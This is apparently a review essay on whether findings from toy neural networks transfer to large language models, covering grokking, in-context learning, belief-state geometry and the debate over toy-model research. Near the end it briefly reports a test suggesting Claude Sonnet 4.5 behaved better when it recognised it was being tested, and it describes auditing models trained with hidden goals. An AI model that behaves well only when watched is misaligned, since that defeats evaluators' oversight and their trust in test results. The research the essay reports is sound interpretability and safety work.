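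The circular representation of numbers clearly carries over from the toy circuit to large language models. So does combining several partial clues, since the last digit and the approximate size play much the same role as two circles with different spacings. The rotation remains a plausible hypothesis for models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Separate paths for rough size and exact digits would not have helped the toy model, because size has no meaning in modular arithmetic.

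### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

Small networks grok after training on the same few thousand examples many times. Language models train on most of their text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for a similar delay between memorising and generalising in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters.

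Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. At ten points in training, they also gave the model a little extra training to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Scores usually began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of related text, and mathematics and programming required the most memorisation. The model generalised at different times for different groups of texts and questions, rather than all at once, which they call local grokking.

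Their most striking plots show the loss on a group of texts levelling off long before accuracy jumps on a matching group of questions. They grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so accuracy would jump at that point whatever the cause. The delay between the two curves is more informative, though it depends on how well the texts match the questions.

"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for the toy networks. A model can have a low loss on a text it has never seen because it has learned enough from similar texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have counted this as generalization. In the toy networks, by contrast, near-perfect accuracy on the training examples came with poor accuracy on new examples of the same task.

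There is some evidence of a change inside OLMoE. For texts it had already memorised, tokens' routes through its experts became more alike as training continued, even though the loss hardly changed. This resembles the slow growth of the rotation circuit before accuracy improved, but researchers don't yet know what shared computation the routes perform.

Li and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Ang Lv and others, who trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The model's overall loss fell quickly, but its ability to copy from earlier in the text improved later and abruptly. Overall loss can level off while a model is still learning a particular skill, so this pattern can resemble grokking even when the skill doesn't replace a memorised solution.

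So far, there is evidence that two open models show delayed improvement on some skills, but not that they follow the full sequence seen in the toy networks. Pretraining may become more like toy-network training if developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training on the same data could then lead models from memorizing to generalizing. This suggestion is based on small arithmetic tasks in which an exact rule accounts for every example, and most text has no such rule.

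## Do invented sequence tasks explain how models use their context?

Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will usually answer "dog". This is in-context learning from examples, and induction heads explain only part of it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that the model might be learning a new task from the examples or just recognising one from its training data.

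Invented sequences can separate the two, because the experimenter knows every task in the training data and the best possible answer to each.

### Fitting a line inside a prompt

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and y = w·x, where w is another list of 20 random numbers. Each prompt has its own w, so the network has to work it out from the examples.

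The standard method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Without noise, 20 examples determine the 20 weights exactly. With fewer than 20 examples, the transformer did about as well as least squares. Its average squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score 1.

The network must have learned a method for fitting the examples, because memorizing w's from training can't explain this result. It saw 32 million different w's during training, but using the one closest to a new w would still give an error of about 0.2. When training included only 10,000 different w's, using the closest would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before.

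### One layer of attention, one step of learning

That method could be gradient descent, which developers use to train networks. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of this procedure.

Suppose we want to fit a linear model, y = Wx, to N examples. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

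ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x_q after one step is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head does something very similar when it uses the dot products of its query with earlier keys to weight the information it collects (the "values"). The two calculations match as follows:

| Gradient descent | Attention |
|---|---|
| Example input, xᵢ | Key |
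| Remaining error on the example, yᵢ − Wxᵢ | Value |
| New input, x_q | Query |
| Step size divided by the number of examples, η/N | Scaling of the head's output |
| Another step | Another layer |

The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the exponential function that ordinary attention applies to the dot products.

For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3, half the correct answer of 6. The same layer also replaces the y-values in the examples with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer adds 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

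Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the descent. The researchers suggested that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of the process.

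### Do language models run gradient descent?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that these experiments don't show how language models learn in context. The experiments show that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, and that training only on regression prompts can produce such weights. But language models train on ordinary text, which doesn't consist of paired inputs and outputs from one family of tasks.

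Shen and colleagues also argue that the weights von Oswald and colleagues constructed are far sparser than real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so less sparse matrices could produce the same result. A stronger objection is that the scaling factor η/N depends on the number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how a model would adjust it to each prompt.

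Shen and colleagues' strongest argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is that the two differ in their sensitivity to the order of examples. Gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model can give different answers when someone reorders the examples in its prompt. They confirmed this difference on LLaMA-7B and found that the two also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

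These comparisons mostly test a stronger claim than von Oswald and colleagues made. In the regression experiments, gradient descent fits a small linear model that exists only in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes LLaMA's weights. A language model could fit a small model in its activations even if its in-context learning doesn't resemble fine-tuning.

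*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction and rejects the stronger claim as it stands. An earlier study had reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that models with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as the trained model on one of the two main similarity measures.

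They also identified a reason to expect a mismatch. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals sent back from later layers, but a model reading a prompt can only pass information forwards. When they changed gradient descent so that each layer learned without signals from later ones, its average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

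The evidence from LLaMA-7B and this smaller model counts against the idea that prompting is a hidden form of fine-tuning. It doesn't settle whether language models fit small models inside their activations when a prompt requires it. They may not need to for familiar tasks such as naming capitals, since the function-vector heads described earlier can represent a task the model has already learned.

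### When a network memorises instead

The regression networks had to use their context because each prompt had its own rule. A network trained on text can also store facts in its weights, such as that Paris is in France. But to identify Anna's brother in a new story, it has to use the context.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied which kinds of training data lead networks to use their context. The data had to be "bursty", meaning that an item appears several times close together and seldom elsewhere, and had to contain many rare classes of item. In-context learning was also stronger when an item's meaning could change. Characters' names in fiction have all three properties. "Anna" may appear on every page of one novel, be absent from the next, and refer to someone else in a third.

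The networks could learn both to memorise and to use their context if item frequencies followed a Zipfian curve, as word frequencies do. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, didn't learn to use their context from the same data.

The number of different tasks in the training data also matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) returned to linear regression but used a limited list of w's. The best strategy for such training data is to work out which w on the list fits the examples. With a short list, the transformer did roughly this. Once the list was long enough, though still finite, the transformer could also learn tasks that weren't on it, because it no longer used the best strategy for its training data. In the set-up that Garg and colleagues used, 10,000 w's were enough. That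 number comes from a particular network and problems with 20 weights, so we can infer little from it about how many tasks a language model needs.

Networks can also lose their ability to learn in context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic data on which a network could succeed either by memorising or by reading the context. In-context learning often appeared first and then faded with further training, in networks of various sizes and on several datasets. This could be a problem for developers who train small models for a very long time to reduce running costs.

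In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning is a hybrid that relies partly on memory and partly on the context. The two strategies compete but share parts of their circuits, and in this set-up in-context learning couldn't appear quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing too. The researchers used this explanation to design a set-up in which in-context learning lasted.

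There is some evidence from language models on both points. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on very short sequences, which fits the idea that items must recur within a context. On fading, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at several points during its training. Its ability to classify news articles from examples stayed roughly constant, although its weights kept changing. This is only one model and one task, but there is also reason to expect less fading in language models, because new text keeps introducing names and facts that a model can't have memorised.

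### Inferring the source

In-context learning may not need a special explanation. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that it follows from training on a mixture of sources. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. Before the first toss, either coin is equally likely. After three heads in a row, the first coin is 64 times as likely as the second, so a good predictor should give heads a probability of about 79%. Its predictions improve along the sequence, without any change to its weights, because the tosses give evidence about which coin produced them. With many different coins, the part of the loss due to not knowing which coin was used falls as a power law in context length.

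A source can also change state while it produces a sequence, so a predictor has to keep estimating which state the source is in. According to computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, the best possible predictor must track the probability of each of the source's hidden states, given everything seen so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

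In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this theory to predict what the activations of a small transformer should look like. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces A, B or C. Each state produces its own letter (A for the first, B for the second and C for the third) 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

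If η is the current list of probabilities, the new list after letter x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another and producing x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the predictor has seen a single A, which gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and the next letter is B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
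|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the chance of producing B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divide by the total (0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now most likely, but state 1 is still plausible because the source might have stayed there and produced an unusual letter. If the second letter had also been A, the probability of state 1 would have risen to about 0.97.

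### The fractal in the activations

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point towards one of the corners. Letter A squeezes the whole triangle of possible points into a smaller, distorted copy near the first corner, and B and C do the same near the other two. Each possible next letter squeezes all three copies again, making nine smaller ones in total. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

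Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe from its 64 activations to the correct probabilities, and the probe's output formed the predicted fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe could not reproduce just any pattern it was fitted to.

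However, a linear probe can't distinguish Mess3's belief states from its next-letter probabilities, because a linear formula converts each into the other. A second source avoids this problem. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Here, different belief states can imply the same next-bit probabilities. The distances between the network's representations closely matched those between belief states (R² = 0.95) but not those between next-bit predictions (0.31). No single layer contained this structure, so the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find it.

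Probes show that the information is present but not how the network computes it. The update rule processes letters one at a time, while attention processes many positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads use a version of the rule modified to run in parallel. They could predict the attention patterns in detail by adding this constraint to the equations.

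### Keeping separate things separate

The theory has a problem with language, because a model has far too few dimensions to keep a separate probability for every situation a text might describe. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested one way around this by running five small sources in parallel and combining their outputs into a single token. Tracking every combination of the sources' hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each source separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

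The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate because the uncertainties about the five sources become linked. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, and used more only later.

Sources can also influence each other, as people in a conversation do. In *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents that react to each other. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent chooses between two actions, tracking them separately takes 7 dimensions, compared with 17 for tracking them jointly. The transformers again kept a separate set of probabilities for each agent. When the researchers replaced one agent's set with another, the next prediction changed almost exactly as it should, although this didn't work for every process they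 tried. Merging some tokens could also destroy the separation. Real text might have a similar effect, since words seldom record everything that distinguishes one situation from another.

### Invented sources, real language models

All of these networks were tested on the same source they were trained on. Two studies instead gave invented sequences to ordinary language models. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approximated the distribution, and its activations lay along smooth curves that corresponded to the mean and the spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model quickly adjusted the mean of its predictions but predicted too wide a spread for about 300 tokens. Moving the activations in a straight line from one mean towards another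 also made the predicted spread too wide, but moving them along the curve largely avoided this.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues came closer to the original experiment in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026). They tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden-state sources, most of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

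Probes also scored fairly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so part of this accuracy simply reflects the model's memory of recent letters. But for two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief states than next-letter probabilities could supply. When the researchers replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that encoded a different belief state, the model's predictions matched the new state about as well as its normal predictions matched the original one. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

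This is good evidence that the geometry carries over to models with up to 9 billion parameters, at least for prompts from suitable sources. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and the smallest Gemma model gave weaker results. Thousands of letters from a simple random process are also very different from what people normally give a language model.

### Looking for belief states in natural text

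Nobody knows the hidden states of natural text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one to synthetic text. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The hidden state was the choice of direction, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The documents read more or less like ordinary web text. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on them.

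A probe recovered the correct probabilities from the new model with an R² of 0.49. The hidden state it rated most likely was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma and the rules of the ring. However, a control model trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven states reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the style of the current passage, and the small remainder suggests that the model learned how the states follow one another.

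The arrangement of the eight states is more convincing. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each state, using only the part of each document before the first switch so that traces of a previous state couldn't create a false ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the averages best. In the control models, the true order did not fit unusually well. This supports the earlier explanation that the circle of months comes from the statistics of text.

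*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. The search found 13 candidates, each a group of sparse autoencoder directions whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. If position within such a shape represents a set of probabilities, it should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least some of the text, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

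Only one of the five groups also gave good results when Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, not in the middle of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain and a mixture of probabilities should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

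In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes could predict the ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, and pushing the activations towards "happiness" changed later ratings as expected. The distances between emotions in the ratings also correlated with those in the activations, at 0.92. The model keeps a running estimate of a story's mood, but there is no correct set of probabilities to compare it with. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model updates its estimate by a rule like the one that worked for Mess3.

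## How can one tell whether a toy result will carry over?

Some toy results held up in language models, some failed, and some held for a reason that was absent from the toy model. Researchers would like to know which to expect before they spend months on a large model. Physicists have a general argument for ignoring most details of a magnet, but nobody has a comparable one for neural networks yet. So researchers have to test toy results one at a time, and they disagree about whether this is worth the effort.

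### Which details drop out?

A neural-network counterpart to renormalization would have to show that a result doesn't depend on a network's size, its design or the details of its training data. Simon and colleagues review the evidence on all three, which is strongest for size.

Many theorists treat a practical network as a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecast computed on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, but it already has a practical use. With the usual settings, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) falls as a network gets wider. The theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to adjust starting weights and step sizes for width so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then choose the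 rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

This is a good example of a small model predicting something about a large one for a known reason, though the prediction is about a training setting rather than a circuit or an arrangement of features. The theory also doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

Even at infinite width, how a network learns depends on how its output shrinks as width grows. Its internal features either hardly change during training or adapt to the data, and every workable choice of scaling leads to one of these two limits. A toy network in the first limit would tell us little about how a language model in the second learns its features.

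The evidence on design is more mixed. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures are very different. As language models get better at predicting text, their representations also become more like those of vision models. However, Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found this convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. For example, two networks might place the same items closest to each other but differ in the larger distances. Simon and colleagues therefore list it as an open problem to find the "representation universality classes", the ranges of settings within which networks learn similar representations.

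Of the details that differ between a toy model and a large one, the training data seem the most likely to matter. In a magnet, the number of dimensions still matters when most other details don't, and the same may be true of the data's statistics in a network. Natural datasets share some properties, such as Zipfian word frequencies. If a few such statistics determine what a network learns, a toy dataset would only need to reproduce those. Simon and colleagues think this may often be the case, but nobody knows which statistics are needed. The original toy model of superposition, for example, left out correlations between features, which turned out to help shape the geometry of their representations.

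Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the systems they care about. The Ising model belongs to the same universality class as many of the systems it is used to model, but a network with two hidden dimensions and invented data may not belong to the same class as a language model, even if all large language models turn out to be alike. The evidence that representations become more similar as models grow also suggests that exceptions will be most common among small models.

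Simon and colleagues value solvable toy models because these show researchers what to look for in realistic networks, but they give no general reason to expect that researchers will find it there. In physics, the evidence for universality included critical exponents shared by different physical systems, whereas no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of neural scaling laws across realistic settings.

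### How a toy result fails

The failures in earlier sections had four main causes:

| Cause | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic data | Independent features form polygons, while correlated words form clusters | Make the data more realistic |
| Unrealistic objective or network | A network shares its neurons among all features under one loss and ignores half the features under another | Change the loss or the design |
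| Accident of the set-up | A residual connection mixed the features and made a task easier to beat | Remove the suspected cause |
| Right behaviour, different reason | Loss may fall with width because of superposition or because wider models are also deeper | Find a case where the explanations disagree |

Unrealistic data and objectives are the easiest problems to deal with, because the experimenter chose them and can list them. Accidental problems are harder because the experimenter doesn't know to list them. The researchers knew their network had a residual connection, for example, but didn't know that it changed the problem the neurons had to solve.

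When a toy result holds in a real model for a different reason, the difference is hard to notice because the real model still behaves as the toy model predicts. Being wrong about the reason matters when conditions change. For example, if superposition causes the improvement with width, widening a language model without adding layers should help as much as expected, but if the improvement comes mostly from extra layers, widening alone will help less than expected.

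A synthetic test can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is, if the tool fails only because the synthetic problem is harder than the real one.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The simplest test is to remove the mechanism that supposedly produces the effect and see whether the effect disappears. Bhagat and colleagues used this test to trace their network's advantage to the accidental mixing of features. It takes few resources and often settles whether the mechanism causes the effect in the toy model. It can expose an artifact, but it can't show that a language model uses the same mechanism.

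A stronger test is to relax one assumption at a time until the toy model resembles the real one. Liu calls this interpolation. He reasons that if researchers fully understand a toy model and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change at some step between them. Finding that step shows which difference between the two models matters.

Liu describes a project he supervised in which a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images did something unexpected. A student reproduced the effect with a simple network and two-dimensional data, but it was unclear whether the cause was the same, and the quantity they had measured in the toy model didn't transfer to the real one. The student had simplified the network and the data at the same time. Liu advised keeping a realistic network and shrinking the data to ten images, one from each class. If the effect then changed, the student would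 know that the data were responsible.

Researchers can also start from the real model. In another of Liu's projects, a student's simple dataset failed to reproduce a strange behaviour, and making the dataset more complicated didn't help. The team then noticed that they could simplify the real data by adjusting a setting.

Researchers can take similar steps with the network. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's work on interpretability, released 12 toy language models with one to four layers and suggested looking for tasks that become possible with each extra layer. For example, the two-layer induction circuit may fail when a name that was split into two tokens earlier in a text reappears as a single token. Researchers could check whether a three-layer model handles this case, and how.

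Interpolation, which relaxes a toy model's assumptions one by one, can miss changes that matter only in combination. With five assumptions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the model, and interpolation visits only six. In the experiment on the months of the year, for example, correlated features formed a circle only in the narrower networks. Someone who added correlations to a network with eight dimensions might have concluded that correlations did not affect the geometry.

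A third test is to fix a numerical prediction before measuring the real model. A good example comes from the mathematics of training. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and a loss of ½sw², where s is the curvature of the loss. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If η is 0.02 and s is 90, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so the weight overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. If s is 110, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so the weight ends up further from zero each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 100 here.

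The learning rate η therefore gives a prediction of the largest curvature before training begins, with no constants to adjust afterwards. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2021 experiment that trained three kinds of image classifier using gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. The largest curvature rose during training and then stayed at or just above 2/η, including when the experimenters changed the learning rate.

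But the one-weight model also predicts that training will blow up beyond the boundary, and it didn't. In a real network the curvature varies, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. The toy model's curvature is constant, so it gets the boundary right but can't explain what happens beyond it. A toy result can therefore match a real network's numbers well and still leave part of the mechanism unexplained.

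Researchers should make the prediction before they know the answer, since otherwise they can adjust a toy model until it matches. A failed prediction can also be very informative. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes one about sparse autoencoders. The team expected classifiers built from a few interpretable directions to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't. The team says it learned far more from tests like this than from months of measuring how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations.

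The strongest of the four tests is to intervene inside the real model. If the toy explanation is right, changing the proposed mechanism should change the model's behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. A rival explanation may predict the same scaling exponent, but it is less likely to predict the same response to a precise intervention. The line-break experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was such a test.

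Interventions can also mislead. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, a behavior Google DeepMind calls self-repair. Finding no effect therefore doesn't prove that the removed part was unimportant.

An effect can also have more than one explanation. Google DeepMind discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represents being tested. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, but the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment. Google DeepMind doubts the second explanation but says researchers need to check for it. One way to check is to compare the effect with that of similar or random directions.

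### Are toy models worth the effort?

These tests don't settle how much time researchers should spend on toy models. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised the field's reliance on toy models in a series of posts that he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). He mainly objected that toy tasks are too easy to explain. People already know how to add numbers or complete a repeated pattern, so they can guess what a network might be doing. But developers use neural networks for problems nobody knows how to program, and a dangerous failure in an advanced system is unlikely to have such a simple cause.

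This is a serious objection to treating success on toy tasks as evidence that a method will scale, but a weaker objection to the findings themselves. Researchers already knew how to add, but they still had to discover that a small network does it by rotating points around circles. Researchers later found circular representations of numbers in language models.

Casper also objected that researchers seldom explain how they choose their tasks, so they may report the ones that happened to work. He thought exploratory work was valuable but took up too much of the field's effort. One reader replied that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real problems. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other methods, and that he had seen no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

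Nanda's criticism is narrower. In an interview, he described people who build elegant theories from toy models with no plan to check them on the language models they care about, and he called this a crucial mistake.

By late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems it could test on current models. Nanda explained why in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team recommends that exploratory projects begin in a "robustly useful setting", such as the reasoning of a current model or a real example of deception. It excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, arguing that researchers who use them can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise.

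Google DeepMind still says that such projects can be excellent, but it wants a convincing connection to an important goal and an objective task on which to measure progress. It also recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has led to anything testable. The team takes this position partly out of urgency, because it gives substantial weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years.

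Some defenders of interpretability share part of this concern. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that good causal theories lead to new techniques and products, but it also urges researchers to study problems that matter, not just toy problems that illustrate a method.

Nanda made one of the clearest cases for studying toy language models before his team changed direction. He acknowledged that understanding them was not the goal, but argued that researchers could use them to find circuits that recur in larger models, with induction heads as his main example, and to learn which techniques and ways of thinking work. He was less sure of the second benefit, because some techniques that worked well in toy models seemed to generalise less well. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of exploration, as long as researchers tested it carefully.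 That condition is consistent with his later criticism, although his view of where to start has changed.

Liu also wants to start small. He would first catalogue how simple networks learn from simple data, then combine the parts into realistic networks, and add the complexity of real data last. He expects the second stage to be almost trivial once the first is complete. That seems optimistic, since even the induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues wrote by hand needed a component missing from the original toy model.

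The essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* compares toy networks to laboratory animals. It recalls that when a reporter asked Judah Folkman, who studied drugs that stop tumours from growing new blood vessels, what his results in mice meant, he replied that researchers could probably cure you if you were a mouse with cancer. The essay also mentions Gregor Mendel, who studied peas because he could isolate and count their traits. It argues that small networks serve the same purpose in interpretability, and that researchers should limit their claims to the systems they have studied.

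The comparison is useful, but it also supports the critics, because many treatments that work in mice fail in people, as the essay acknowledges. Medical researchers accept this because they test promising drugs on people before doctors prescribe them. Interpretability researchers have no comparable routine for testing toy results. Mice also resemble people for a well-understood reason, common ancestry, while a toy network and a language model may share a design and a training method but learn from very different data.

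Another defence is that understanding has to begin with something manageable. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He also expects future AI to differ from today's models, so he wants explanations that show why a safety method works and when it might stop working. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, that are harder to understand than their size suggests. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers will probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand one with billions.

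That is a good argument for small models if the goal is complete understanding. Google DeepMind replies that useful work doesn't require it. A reader commenting on Gao's post adds that complete understanding may be impossible, because a language model contains far more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind.

A comment on Google DeepMind's post defends curiosity more broadly, pointing out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The post agrees that undirected research sometimes produces the most important breakthroughs and says that part of the field should pursue it, but predicts that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it. Newton also tested his mechanics against the motions of the planets, so his example is a better argument for letting researchers choose their own topics than for letting them skip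 checking their results.

The two sides would accept different kinds of evidence:

| Source | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Casper | A tool that finds deliberately planted faults, predicts responses to new inputs, or helps engineers control a system or replace it with a simpler one |
| Google DeepMind | Progress on an objective task, or a correct prediction about how an intervention will change a model's behaviour |
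| Nanda's case for toy language models | Circuits or techniques from small models that also work in larger ones |
| Liu | A connected path from the toy model to the real one, with an explanation wherever the behaviour changes |
| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Explanations that can stand in for a model's activations, and circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, without loss of performance |
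| *the pea the mouse and the llm* | Principles that researchers first establish in small networks and then find in large ones |

Casper and Google DeepMind mostly ask whether a result is useful, while the others ask whether it is true of larger models. A result can meet one standard without meeting the other. Anthropic's researchers changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour while only partly understanding how it worked. A circuit could also be identical in a toy network and a language model and still not help anyone make the language model safer.

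In one kind of experiment that appeals to both sides, researchers train a realistic language model to have a hidden goal, then ask a second team that doesn't know the goal to find it. This keeps the main advantage of synthetic data, a known right answer, without shrinking the network. Google DeepMind considers one such experiment a good test of understanding, but notes a weakness that toy models often share. The second team had access to training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.
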